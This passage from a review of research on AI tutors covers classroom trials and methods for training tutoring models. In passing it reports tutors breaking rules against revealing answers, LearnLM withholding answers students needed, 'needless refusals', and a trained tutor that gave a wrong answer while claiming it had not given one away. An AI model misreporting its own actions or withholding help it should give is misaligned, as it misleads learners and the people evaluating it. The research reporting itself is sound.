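GPT Tutor had both the teachers' material and the rule about hints, while GPT Base had neither, so the trial can't show which of the two prevented the harm. It is also unclear why students gained nothing from GPT Tutor. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues suggest in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) that students may have lost interest once they realised it wouldn't give them the answers.

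### Does free access always harm?

A later experiment found the opposite of what the Turkish trial suggests. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students a text to study for an exam that rewarded good results. Some had only the text. Others could also use an AI tutor, either throughout or only after reading on their own for a while. Access to the tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average, and students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first.

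The students who had to read first did not do better, which suggests that early help does not always replace thinking. The task may explain why these results differ from the Turkish ones. The Turkish students had exercises that a chatbot could finish for them, while Fischer's students had nothing to hand in and could gain little from the tutor except a better understanding of the text.

Homework is more like the Turkish case. *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026) describes a study by David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu of about 27,000 Chinese secondary students. Around 80% started using generative AI between 2023 and 2025, and after five months about half of these had stopped doing their homework independently. Their results later fell on monthly closed-book tests and on the entrance exams for high school and college. The students chose whether and when to start, so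 the study is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial. But it follows ordinary use over many months, which no trial has done on this scale. Its findings concern chatbots giving answers rather than judging students' work, because a student who asks for finished homework submits no work to judge.

### Gains from carefully designed tutors

The largest gains come from a physics course at Harvard. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with classes in which students solved problems together with help from instructors. The trial had 194 students and covered two lessons. Half took the first lesson at home with the tutor while the other half attended class, then they swapped for the second.

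The median score was 2.75 before the lessons. Afterwards it was 4.5 with the tutor and 3.5 in class, so Kestin and colleagues describe the gain with the tutor as more than double the gain in class. They put the effect at 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations, depending on how they calculated it. The students with the tutor also spent less time. This was a demanding comparison, because this kind of class usually teaches better than a lecture. But the tests came soon after each lesson. Students at home could also work at their own pace, which a class can't offer, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with AI.

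The researchers had planned the tutor's lesson in detail and supplied worked solutions, so it didn't have to rely on its own. KQED reports that staff also scheduled the home sessions and supervised them over Zoom, so students had little chance to disengage. The tutor had no explicit learner model. Kestin told KQED that current AI isn't good at anything that requires knowing a lot about a person, such as what a student has already learned in class.

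This result counts against the strong form of the claim that adaptation needs an explicit, continuing estimate of the student, because a tutor with a good lesson plan and almost no knowledge of the individual produced large gains. However, students in one Harvard course probably differ less in what they know than those in an ordinary school class, so treating them alike does less harm.

The LearnLM trial in British schools, described earlier for tutors' edits, also measured learning. According to FutureEd, a research centre, 165 students aged 13 to 15 took part in May and June 2025. They practised maths on Eedi, and those who needed help chatted with either a human tutor or the supervised LearnLM. After a chat with LearnLM, students solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% after a chat with a human tutor alone.

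The researchers call the trial exploratory, and a gap of 5.5 points is uncertain with so few students. The trial suggests that a supervised model can be about as effective as a human tutor in a text chat. It provides much weaker evidence about an unsupervised model, because the supervising tutors corrected the pace of some messages and so removed some of the misjudgements that worry critics before students could be affected.

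### Working through mistakes

A tutor can respond to a mistake by explaining it or by questioning the student until they correct it themselves. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) compared the two approaches in an online experiment with 400 American adults who had failed to write an equation for the sides of a fenced enclosure.

All participants then tried three practice problems. In one, 500 feet of fencing surrounds a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate, which gives 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. After each attempt, about a quarter of the participants saw only the correct equation. Another quarter saw the equation and a general explanation, and a third group got both plus a few sentences from Gemini 3.5 Flash about their own mistake. The rest chatted with Gemini, which asked guiding questions and gave the answer only if the participant still had no correct equation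 after six replies.

One participant wrote x + 2y = 500 for the yard with the gate. The tutor asked for the perimeter without a gate, and the participant answered correctly but then removed a whole side to make room for the gate. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only ten feet of it, and the participant corrected the equation.

In the chats, participants corrected 131 of their 206 mistakes (64%). On harder versions of the practised problems, they scored nine percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than the two groups that had read explanations. They also found the session less frustrating.

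The result is promising but fragile. Its p-value of 0.048 only just meets the usual standard for statistical significance. The chats brought no advantage on a problem like the one participants had failed at the start, or on one that combined several skills. The test came immediately after practice. The chat group also spent 13.3 minutes on the three problems, while the others spent about seven, and Asher and colleagues didn't give the others extra problems to make up the difference. However, they had publicly predicted that the chats would bring no benefit, so they can't have designed their analysis to find one.

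The personalised explanations are more relevant to judging students, because they told participants what was wrong with their own equation. Yet these participants learned no more than those who read only the general explanation, possibly because the general explanation already contained what they needed. If so, telling students a correct diagnosis may help them little, and using it to choose the next question, as in the example of the gate, may help more. The experiment can't confirm this, because the groups also differed in how much they practised.

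Participants who received an explanation or a chat rated the feedback 0.45 standard deviations more helpful than those who saw only the correct equation, but they did not reliably score higher on any part of the test. A company that evaluates its tutor by students' ratings could easily overestimate how much it helps them learn.

### Three right answers in a row

Oreopoulos and colleagues tested an AI tutor with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County, Tennessee, in March 2026. All used a practice site with videos, worked solutions and instant feedback. The researchers randomly gave some an AI tutor that avoided direct answers. They also gave some a mastery rule, under which students had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. A week later the students took a short test.

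Students with the AI tutor were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake, though they worked more slowly and finished fewer questions. Among those under the mastery rule, the AI raised scores on the first type of exercise a week later by about three percentage points, a marginally significant gain. It made essentially no difference on the same type of question for a topic the students hadn't practised. The gain is small, but it is what the AI added to a site that already teaches, and the practice session lasted only one class.

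The mastery rule increased the share of students who reached three right answers in a row by 28.7 percentage points, but on its own it brought no clear gain on the later test. In the bracket exercise, three unaided answers were enough to take the estimate past 0.95. The Tennessee result suggests that a student with such a run may know the method at the time but not retain it. A tutor that treats the run as lasting mastery will overestimate some students, even if it marks every answer correctly and whether or not it uses a language model.

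### Students who ignore the tutor

Many students hardly use the tutors they are given. Asher and colleagues summarise a two-year trial in 18 middle schools of Khanmigo, the chatbot tutor on the practice site Khan Academy. Nearly every student tried it, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised. Students used it in 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, roughly what Khan Academy achieves without the chatbot.

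Younger children used an AI reading tutor even less. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two randomised trials in elementary schools that set aside time for the tutor. Nearly half of the children who worked independently never used it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. When an adult sat with the children to keep them engaged, use rose by one to four minutes a week. A tutor used this little can't help children much, or harm them much by misjudging them.

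Students who do start a conversation often don't follow the tutor's lead. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu and colleagues report analysing 9,490 chats from nine collections. They measured uptake, or how far a student goes along with the tutor's scaffolding, for instance by answering its questions. Scores range from −1, when the student always sets the direction, to 1, when the student always follows the tutor.

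| Source of the chats | Average uptake |
|---|---|
| Real pupils with human tutors | 0.76 |
| Three other collections used to test AI tutors, mostly with simulated students | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Selected examples from a Khan Academy chatbot | 0.68 |
| Two university chatbots with instructions to scaffold | 0.30 and 0.36 |
| Two university chatbots without such instructions | −0.07 and −0.02 |

GPT-5-mini assigned the scores, and two human raters agreed with about 79% of those they checked. The analysis left out chats with only one exchange, so students who asked for an answer and left aren't in the figures.

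The first row suggests that students don't simply dislike scaffolding, since real pupils accepted it from human tutors. Neagu and colleagues point out that students can ignore a chatbot's question without social consequences, but might seem rude or incapable if they ignored a person's. The settings also differed. The pupils were doing school maths in sessions led by a tutor, while most of the chatbot users were university students who started the chats themselves.

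Neagu and colleagues argue that bypassing the scaffolding need not harm learning. Research on help-seeking distinguishes students who ask for just enough help to carry on from those who ask for the answer just to finish. A student who ignores a guiding question to ask about a definition may know exactly what they are missing. Another may have been stuck for hours and need a direct answer more than another hint. The chat alone rarely shows which is the case, so the tutor may be wrong about what the student wants to achieve even when it is right about what they know.

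This argument is reasonable, and Fischer's students, who did best with free access to a tutor, support it, but the Turkish students are a counterexample. The study of uptake didn't measure learning, so it can't show which case is more common. Its findings do make it harder to apply results from simulated conversations to real ones. CoMeT's learners, too, often left the tutor's question unanswered.

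### The University of Maryland trial

In October 2026, the education researcher Jing Liu released two studies with opposite results, both described in *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026). The more positive one followed 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, who had access to Goblins, a maths site with an AI tutor that students can use by writing, drawing or talking. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used the site less or not at all.

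The Arizona study can't show that Goblins caused the gain, because keener students may have used it more. Its clearest finding is that half of the students reached two problems a week, which is a lot for educational software, though only 6% used the site for half an hour a week or more. Barshay suggests that having teachers choose the problems helped engagement. The study provides little evidence on whether the tutor judged students correctly.

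The other study, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, was a trial with 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. The researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, and drew its answers from course materials that the instructor had selected. Instructors could choose between a mode that answered directly and one that tutored.

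| Outcome | Effect of access, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Final grade, sections of the same course | −0.37 |
| Final grade, all courses | −0.29 |
| Pages viewed on the course site, same course | −0.37 |
| Days active on the course site, same course | −0.51 |
| Participation in online course activities, same course | −0.90 |

Homework scores stayed level or fell, so these students didn't get even the improvement in performance that the Turkish students had. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to college, although Liu and colleagues found little evidence of other differences between groups.

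The estimate for all courses is uncertain, with a p-value between the usual limit of 0.05 and 0.10. The trial is also less precise than the number of students suggests. The researchers randomised instructors, so a few strict markers in one group could shift the average, however many students they taught. The larger figure of −0.37 comes from a better comparison, between sections of the same course, but from fewer instructors. Final grades are also an imperfect measure of learning, since they can include homework and participation as well as exams.

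The most serious objection is that only about 15% of the students with access to the assistant opened it, and around 40% of those did so only once, as Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* Most of the use came from one or two science and technology courses. Bartanen would expect no measurable effect from a tool that so few students used, and thinks readers could reasonably dismiss the findings for this reason alone.

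Some arithmetic supports this. If the assistant harmed only its users, each would have had to lose about 1.9 standard deviations for the average grade to fall by 0.29 (0.29 ÷ 0.15). A loss that large would move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%, which isn't believable for students who mostly asked a chatbot a few questions.

The University of Maryland's own summary, *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, adds that the findings held even for students who had access to the assistant but never used it. So if the effect is real, it must have reached those students by some means other than using the assistant. An official assistant may, for example, make AI seem more acceptable and lead students to rely on ChatGPT. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, notes that students had other AI tools. But students in the comparison courses had them too,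 so these tools could explain the effect only if offering the assistant changed how students used them.

Instructors may also have changed their courses, perhaps setting fewer online activities because they expected students to ask the assistant. The result would then be a real effect of course design. But if the instructors who received the assistant already happened to set fewer activities, the result would be partly chance. Chance differences between the two groups of instructors seem at least as likely to explain such large effects as anything the assistant did. The trial is better evidence that the assistant failed to help than that it lowered grades. A smaller trial of a similar tool in a marketing course, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning*, found no significant difference in grades, interest or confidence.

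The assistant's judgement of students is unlikely to have caused the lower grades. It could not judge the 85% who never opened it. Of the requests it received, 73.8% were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. Few instructors used the tutoring mode, and only two still had it switched on at the end of the term.

Still, the trial suggests that adapting a chatbot to its setting may not be enough. This one had the course materials and was available on the course site, and instructors could control it. It had no data on how students learn or what each of them knew, but such data wouldn't have helped students who didn't use it. The university hasn't released the assistant to the whole campus. Its provost, Jennifer King Rice, told Palmer that the study had produced no clear findings and that the university first needed to know how to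 support such tools.

### A trial that changed only the judgement

One experiment isolates the effect of estimating what students know. *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* (Needleman, 2026) describes a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All students had the same chatbot and materials. Half received practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. The other half had what was in effect a hybrid tutor, in which an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem based on the student's results and conversations with the chatbot.

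AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* reports that students given the adaptive order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten final exam without devices. Beginners and students at less selective schools gained most. Almost all of the gain came from greater engagement rather than from more or harder problems. Students spent longer on the problems, made more attempts and had better conversations with the chatbot.

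This is the strongest evidence from these trials that judging students well improves learning. The exam measured what students could do alone, and the groups differed only in how the system chose their problems. Both groups had a chatbot, so the result also shows that a chatbot alone left room for improvement. But the comparison group got problems in a fixed order, not problems chosen from an inflated estimate of their knowledge, so the trial can't show how much an overestimate would reduce learning.

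## Prompts and fine-tuning that teach a model to tutor

In the Taipei trial, every student had the same chatbot, and only the choice of problems differed. Most developers who want a better tutor instead try to change how the chatbot teaches. They can write instructions in the prompt, train the model on examples of good tutoring, or train it with a reward for tutoring well. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, while instructions change only the text it receives before it replies.

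### Instructions in the prompt

A developer might put three rules at the start of every conversation: don't reveal the answer, ask one question at a time, and move to the next topic once the student has answered three questions correctly. When the student in the bracket exercise pastes in 6x + 4 − 2 = 16, a chatbot without these rules would probably show the corrected line. With them, it might ask, "What does the 3 in front of the bracket multiply?" If the developer deletes the rules, the chatbot goes back to its old behaviour.

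The rules about answers and questions cover only what the tutor says. To follow the rule about three correct answers, the model must also mark each of the student's answers correctly. Even then it may move on too soon, since three correct answers in a row produced no clear lasting gain in Tennessee.

Models sometimes break even simple rules in their prompts. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) had models tutor a simulated student with a prompt that forbade giving away the answer. By another model's count, GPT-4o gave it away in 35% of conversations and the largest Qwen2.5 model in 61%.

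Polygence, an online tutoring company for student projects, spent months in 2024 trying to build a tutor by prompting GPT-4. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) reports that the prompts grew to between 500 and 1,000 words and that GPT-4 couldn't follow all the instructions in them. Shorter prompts for each stage of a project helped, but even the number of questions per message remained inconsistent. Perczel and Chow run Polygence, which has since trained its own model. Current models follow instructions far better than GPT-4.

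### Training on example dialogues

In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust a model's weights to make it more likely to write what the tutor wrote in example conversations. Perczel and colleagues used Polygence's records of more than 100,000 hours of tutoring, in which students work with one tutor for four to six months. Software transcribed the calls and removed details that could identify a tutor, as well as interruptions such as "gotcha".

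Suppose that in one tutoring record, a student wants to write a program that predicts football results, and the tutor asks, "Have you done any coding before?" Without fine-tuning, a model might reply with a long plan. Fine-tuning on this conversation makes the tutor's question slightly more probable. After many similar examples, the model tends to ask about coding experience first, even without an instruction.

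The researchers compared human tutors with general-purpose models on six measures:

| Measure | Human tutors | Most general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Student's share of the words | about 30% | 5–15% |
| Words per tutor message | 72 | 150–300 |
| Questions per message that contains any | 1.5 | 3–4 |
| Turns before the tutor wraps up | 150–160 | 30–80 |
| Known facts about the student that the tutor uncovers | 100% by definition | 40–45% |
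| Coding projects in which the tutor checks coding skills | nearly all | 50–80% |

Fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o moved both closer to the human figures on every measure. It roughly doubled the student's share of the words and made conversations about 50% longer.

No real students tested the tutor. A model trained on the students' side of the records played ten students, and software or another language model scored the conversations. Polygence staff also tried the tutor while pretending to be students. Some of the original gap may come from comparing speech with writing, since people take shorter turns on a call. Perczel and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could do well on all six measures with the right prompt, so a high score doesn't guarantee good teaching.

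The share of facts about the student that the tutor uncovers comes closest to measuring how well it knows the student. This share improved more slowly than the simpler conversational measures and stayed far below 100%. Asking about skills also isn't enough to get the difficulty right. Polygence's human tutors nearly always check coding skills, yet about 20% of coding projects still have problems with their scope or the student's skill.

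Developers without such records can generate dialogues with a language model. In *From Solver to Tutor*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) produced 150,000 maths dialogues this way and trained a small maths model on a mix of these and general conversations. Their test, KMP-Bench, gives a model a tutoring dialogue that stops just before the tutor speaks, and the model writes the next message. Gemini 2.0 Flash then compares this message with the original. Human experts agreed with about 90% of its judgements in a check of 300 replies.

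Messages from the maths model trained on the 150,000 dialogues won 37% of comparisons, against 24% for the standard chat version of the same model. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model of the same size without this training, won 55%, which suggests that a better starting model would have helped more than the dialogues did.

### Training with a reward

Reinforcement learning can train a tutor without example replies. The model holds many conversations, each receives a score, and training makes the kinds of replies in high-scoring conversations more likely. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used a small Qwen model as the tutor and Llama 3.1 8B as the student, with 10,000 maths problems that the student usually got wrong.

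After each conversation, the student tried the problem eight times. The share it got right is r_sol. Another model checked whether the tutor had given away the solution or tutored in a poor style, for instance by talking too much. If the conversation passed every check, r_ped was 1, and otherwise it was 0. The main reward was:

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1)λ

Here λ is the penalty for bad tutoring. Suppose the tutor states the answer in one conversation and the student gets all eight attempts right. With λ = 0.75, the reward is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. In another conversation on the same problem, the tutor asks acceptable questions and the student gets five of eight right, so the reward is 0.625. Training therefore favours asking questions. With no penalty, the rewards would be 1 and 0.625, and the model would learn to state the answer.

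The results followed this pattern:

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with a prompt only | 11 points | 29% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36 points | 90% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25 points | 11% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21 points | 5% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt only | 33 points | 35% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash, Google's tutoring model | 4 points | 1% |

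A training run costs about $400, so this is a cheap way to change how a tutor behaves. However, the simulated student could see the whole conversation when it made its final attempts, so it could copy from the tutor. Its success therefore measures performance with help, which was a very poor guide to learning in the Turkish trial. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the method with real students and that a delayed test would measure learning better.

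One of the paper's sample conversations shows a more basic weakness. A student presses the square root key instead of the x² key and gets 9, and the question is what the answer should have been. The number entered must have been 81, so the right answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor trained with λ = 0.75 asked short, friendly questions, stated that the answer was 81, said it wasn't giving the answer away, and congratulated the student on working it out alone. The paper presents this as a good example of guidance, although the answer is wrong and came from the tutor.

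The choice of simulated student also affects what the tutor learns. *StudentSim* reports a small chess experiment in which a tutor trained with a simulator of students in general was rated higher than one trained with GPT-5.4 prompted to play a student. This fits the earlier evidence that prompted models have too much knowledge to simulate students realistically. *PEARL* (2026) describes a simulator with explicit levels of mastery and a reward that depends on the student's changing state. Developers can set the mastery level of a simulated student, but a tutor has to infer a real child's.

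### LearnLM and Gemini

Google's *LearnLM* (2024) argues that good tutoring varies too much between subjects, ages and schools for a company to define it once. The researchers therefore trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to follow whatever teaching instructions a teacher or developer provides. They trained it on example conversations that each began with an instruction describing how the tutor behaved. People also rated how closely the model's replies followed such instructions, and those ratings supplied a reward for training. The researchers found the reward much more effective than the examples alone.

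Experienced tutors evaluated LearnLM. Some played learners in 49 scenarios, and others read the conversations and compared the models. On a scale where 0 means no preference, the readers preferred LearnLM by 31% to GPT-4o, by 11% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 13% to the Gemini model it came from, which is the best measure of what the training added. Those who had played learners, however, had no substantial preference between LearnLM and either Gemini or Claude. One of them complained that LearnLM held back answers even when the student clearly needed them. The researchers write that it is unclear how well such ratings translate into learning.

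KMP-Bench is a test from outside Google, but its judge is a Gemini model. LearnLM 2.0 Flash won 59% of comparisons, and the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash won 41%. LearnLM was much better at challenging students (77% against 51%) but worse at explaining (43% against 50%) and at demonstrating a method (25% against 34%). Training a model to hold back may have made it worse at explaining even when the instructions asked for an explanation.

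Google Cloud now offers LearnLM's improvements directly in Gemini. In *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), experts in various subjects compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. One wrote that Gemini "really understood the student". The comment is useful evidence of how a tutor comes across, but it doesn't show whether the tutor's view of the student was correct.

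### Study modes in the main chatbots

ChatGPT has a study mode, Claude has a learning mode and Gemini has a mode called Guided Learning. Gemini's mode draws on LearnLM's training, as Google's *Guided Learning in Gemini* explains, so it doesn't rely on instructions alone.

These modes are spreading. *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Google introduced Guided Learning in its search engine and in Google Classroom in November 2026. OpenAI has added a ChatGPT feature that refuses to do teenagers' homework, which TechRadar welcomes in *ChatGPT refusing to do teenagers’ homework is exactly how AI should behave*. But when Guided Learning launched in Gemini, Maginative's *Google Launches Guided Learning for Gemini, Joining the AI Tutor Arms Race* noted that students could easily switch back to direct answers.

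Perczel and colleagues tried all three modes in 2025, in dozens of conversations on subjects from quadratic equations to Latin. The modes spent almost no time checking what the student already knew, and when they did check, the answer seemed to have little effect on what followed. When a student was confused, Gemini and Claude rephrased the problem instead of probing for the cause, while ChatGPT still gave answers away with little prompting. This was an informal test by people with a competing product, and all three companies have since released much stronger models, but the problems it found are still worth checking for in the current versions.

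Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes an eight-week trial of Guided Learning with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Guided Learning in some of their lessons, which teachers planned and led. By Google's own analysis, 76.4% of Gemini's messages contained a guiding question and only 2.1% gave a direct solution. Scores in the classes that used Guided Learning rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others. The gain came from the whole programme, including the teachers' planning and students' work in pairs, but the trial shows that a study mode can keep guiding students, and rarely give them solutions, over thousands of real messages.

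### Preventing scaffolding collapse

The Sierra Leone students rarely pressed for answers. The July 2026 paper *Mitigating Scaffolding Collapse in Socratic Tutors via Representation Alignment* tests how tutors respond when a student does. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the persistent student for up to 16 turns, and GPT-5.1 judged whether the tutor had abandoned guided questioning. Qwen3-8B, with only a prompt telling it to teach through questions, abandoned guided questioning in 68% of maths conversations when the student kept asking for the answer.

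The researchers collected 500 good dialogues and generated five bad versions of each. In each bad version, the tutor made a particular mistake, such as revealing the answer or neglecting a misconception. They trained the model first to imitate the good tutor, then to prefer the good tutor's replies to the bad ones. They also examined the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. The hidden states began to resemble those of a collapsed tutor one tutor message before the collapse was visible. The researchers therefore also penalised the model during training if its hidden states for good and bad replies became too similar.

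After training, the model gave way in 32% of maths conversations and in 24% to 31% of conversations in four other subjects. With the reward method of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, the rate in the same maths test was 42%. The penalty on hidden states contributed little to the lower rate. In a separate comparison, adding it reduced the rate only from 37.5% to 36%, though it made the model give way later and cut needless refusals from 14.5% to 6%.

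Resisting pressure isn't always good tutoring. The contingent shift rule recommends demonstrating a step after three failed attempts, but the judge might penalise a tutor for doing so, because the list of failures includes explaining too much and not asking a question. The paper's most relevant test for overestimation is "fake mastery", in which the student pretends to understand. The prompted tutor failed 36% of these conversations. However, the main comparison of training methods used only direct requests for the answer, so it doesn't show whether the new training helps a tutor recognise a false claim to understand.

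### The case that better conduct is enough

Models are improving quickly, and each new one may tutor better without special training. This is partly why Google's researchers moved away from fine-tuning a separate model for each product. Prompts can also have a large effect on current models. In TutorMoments, a different prompt made every model far more likely to challenge students who were ready for it. A school could get much of this benefit immediately, without collecting student data.

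A stronger argument is that good tutoring can itself reveal what the tutor doesn't yet know about the student. A tutor can ask a small question and use the answer to adjust its next message. QUADRATIC adapted its hints this way with hardly any learner model. If a tutor keeps doing this, a wrong first guess about the student may lead to only one unhelpful question. On this view, developers should teach models to ask questions and adapt to the answers, and leave long-term estimates of mastery to systems that plan a whole course.

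This argument is persuasive for help within a single exercise, but it depends on the tutor interpreting each answer correctly and then asking a question the student can learn from. A language model, unlike QUADRATIC, may miss a wrong step or accept "I get it now" without checking.

### Good questions at the wrong level

A model can ask a well-phrased question of the wrong difficulty. For the student in the bracket exercise, a question about rings is too advanced and "What is 3 × 4?" is too easy. Both questions are short, leave the thinking to the student and don't reveal the answer, so a judge that checks only for those qualities would approve both.

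Most of the checks that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used are of this kind. They cover giving away solutions, long messages, tone and who does most of the talking. The other part of the reward offers some protection, because a useless question leaves the simulated student, Llama 3.1 8B, unable to solve the problem. But this trains the tutor to ask questions that help that model, which may differ from the questions that help a 13-year-old.

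KMP-Bench also leaves out much of the judgement that tutoring requires. Before each reply, the model receives details of the student and the lesson, and is told which teaching principle to use, such as challenge or explanation. A real tutor would have to work out whether the student was ready for a challenge.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on whether conduct and judgement improve together. They ran their models on MathTutorBench, which tests both:

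| Skill | Before training | Trained on examples | Trained with a reward, λ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding rated above a human teacher's | 37% | 64% | 57% |
| Judging whether a solution is correct, F1 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Locating the mistake, F1 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Correcting the mistake | 4% | 10% | 5% |

The reward raised the scaffolding score by 20 points and barely changed diagnosis. The model trained on examples became slightly better at locating mistakes but much worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. A trained scoring model rated the scaffolding, so a teacher might not see the same gains. Still, a developer who looked only at the scaffolding scores would not know that the model trained on examples had lost much of its ability to recognise a correct solution.

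The two can improve together if the training data cover both. Shi and colleagues included dialogues about mistakes in their 150,000 training dialogues, and their model's F1 score for finding errors was 0.58, compared with 0.44 for the standard version of the maths model. It also found errors better than the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, but was worse at correcting them. A language model wrote the mistakes for both the training and the test, so the improvement may not carry over to children's mistakes.

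In Sierra Leone, students who were already stronger gained more from Guided Learning. The trial's estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a student who started one standard deviation above the average, and about 0.06 for a student who started one standard deviation below it. The questions may have been too hard for weaker students, but weak reading or little experience with computers, which Google considers likely barriers, could also explain the difference. Students also shared devices in pairs, so even a tutor with an excellent learner model might not have been able to identify which student gave an answer.

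A tutor that can diagnose a student's mistake may still be poorly calibrated, expecting the student to succeed too often. None of the papers on LearnLM, TeachLM, KMP-Bench, reward training or scaffolding collapse reports a model's calibration before and after it learned to tutor. In an experiment by Hooshyar and colleagues, fine-tuning on recorded answers improved Llama's predictions of students' results, but the model was trained to make those predictions rather than to tutor.

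The missing test would take little work. Researchers could give an open model and its tutoring version the same records of real students, then compare each version's predictions of the students' success with their actual results. Training on generated dialogues in which students quickly understand might raise the model's predictions of success, while training on records of students who stay stuck might lower them. Teachers should also rate the difficulty of each version's next question, because training might improve the choice of question without changing the probabilities the model states.

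## Grounding a tutor in data from real learners

Comparing a tutor's predictions with students' results requires records of real students at work. Developers can also use these records to build a tutor or guide it during a lesson. "Grounding in learner data" can refer to any of these uses, so a claim that a tutor is grounded means little until the company explains how it uses the records.

### What grounding means

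| Use of learner data | What happens | In the bracket exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers adjust a model using many students' records | The model learns that students often multiply only the first term |
| Consulting a learner model | The tutor looks up an estimate based on this student's earlier answers | The tutor finds an estimate of 0.24 for brackets and offers a hint |
| Validation | Someone compares the tutor's decisions with what students then do | A developer checks whether students who moved on can still multiply out brackets |

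A tutor can have one kind of grounding without the others. For example, Polygence trained TeachLM on real tutoring sessions but didn't test it with real students. Validation is the most useful kind of grounding for a school because it works even when a company keeps its methods secret.

Many products search a textbook or lecture notes for relevant passages and add them to the prompt. This grounds the content of the reply but adds nothing to the tutor's estimate of the student. For the student who wrote 6x + 4 − 2 = 16, the search might find the textbook's page on brackets, which would make the explanation more accurate and closer to the lesson, but every student in the class would get the same page. The University of Maryland's assistant had this kind of grounding but no data on what each student knew.

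### The case for learner data and the objections to it

The fullest case for grounding comes from the two papers by Hooshyar and colleagues and the think-aloud study by Borchers and colleagues. Roger Azevedo of the University of Central Florida co-authored all three, so their agreement does not come from independent teams.

Borchers and colleagues point out that language models learn mostly from polished text, which contains few records of people learning. They conclude that imitating novices realistically will probably require fine-tuning models on recordings of students thinking aloud and checking the results against such recordings. They recommend this for simulated students, and extending it to tutors is an inference.

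Data from real learners are scarce and sensitive. Worden and colleagues write that a lack of natural-language datasets has held back research on using language models for knowledge tracing. Recordings of children struggling with a problem are hard to anonymise and easy to misuse. These problems are a serious objection to using the data for training, which may need thousands of records. They matter less for validation, because a few hundred answers can reveal a large bias.

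The next premise is that a tutor should follow each student over time, but new students have no history, so a tutor makes its first decisions about them with the least evidence. Developers can partly solve this by borrowing from other students' records or using a short survey. *StudentSim* also cites research in which a language model's representation of the question text improved predictions when there was no history. The language model helps most here, and an ordinary tracer is at its weakest, which is a good reason to combine them.

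Hooshyar and colleagues also rely on the finding that specialised tracers predict answers better than language models do. Most of that evidence comes from narrow exercises with one skill and a clear right answer. Tracing is harder in programming courses, and harder still with essays. Programming students resubmit their code until it works, and the first attempt often fails because of a typing error. Bayesian knowledge tracing would record almost nothing but first-attempt failures and never mark a skill as mastered.

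The further claim that learner models are more transparent, and so more responsible, is true of Bayesian tracing, but in their 2026 paper Hooshyar and colleagues themselves call deep knowledge tracing opaque and warn that it can absorb biases from its data. They cite a review in which Krivich and colleagues found that fewer than half of studies of deep knowledge tracing dealt with problems in the data, and only a small minority checked whether predictions stayed consistent over time. A tracer can also learn to overestimate what students can do alone if its training records include homework they did with a chatbot.

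Hooshyar and colleagues argue that language models cannot replace a learner model because they do not build or maintain one. But a stronger model may infer enough about a student from the conversation, as a human tutor does. In TutorMoments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated struggling and ready students quite differently once prompted to, and the 2025 experiment with Llama 3 8B does not rule out better inference by larger models. Tracking a student for a year is harder, though, than inferring what the student needs in one conversation. If stronger models can do both, developers will need less learner data to build tutors but will still need some to check them.

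Hooshyar and colleagues (2025) go further and conclude that language models alone are unlikely to match the learning gains of intelligent tutoring systems. Their experiment measured only predictions, so it doesn't support a conclusion about learning. The Harvard physics course is evidence against their conclusion, because students there made large gains with a tutor that had no explicit learner model.

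### Passing an estimate to the language model

The simplest hybrid tutor adds the learner model's estimate to the prompt before each reply. In the bracket exercise, it could work like this:

1. Algebra software marks 6x + 4 − 2 = 16 as wrong and links the error to brackets.
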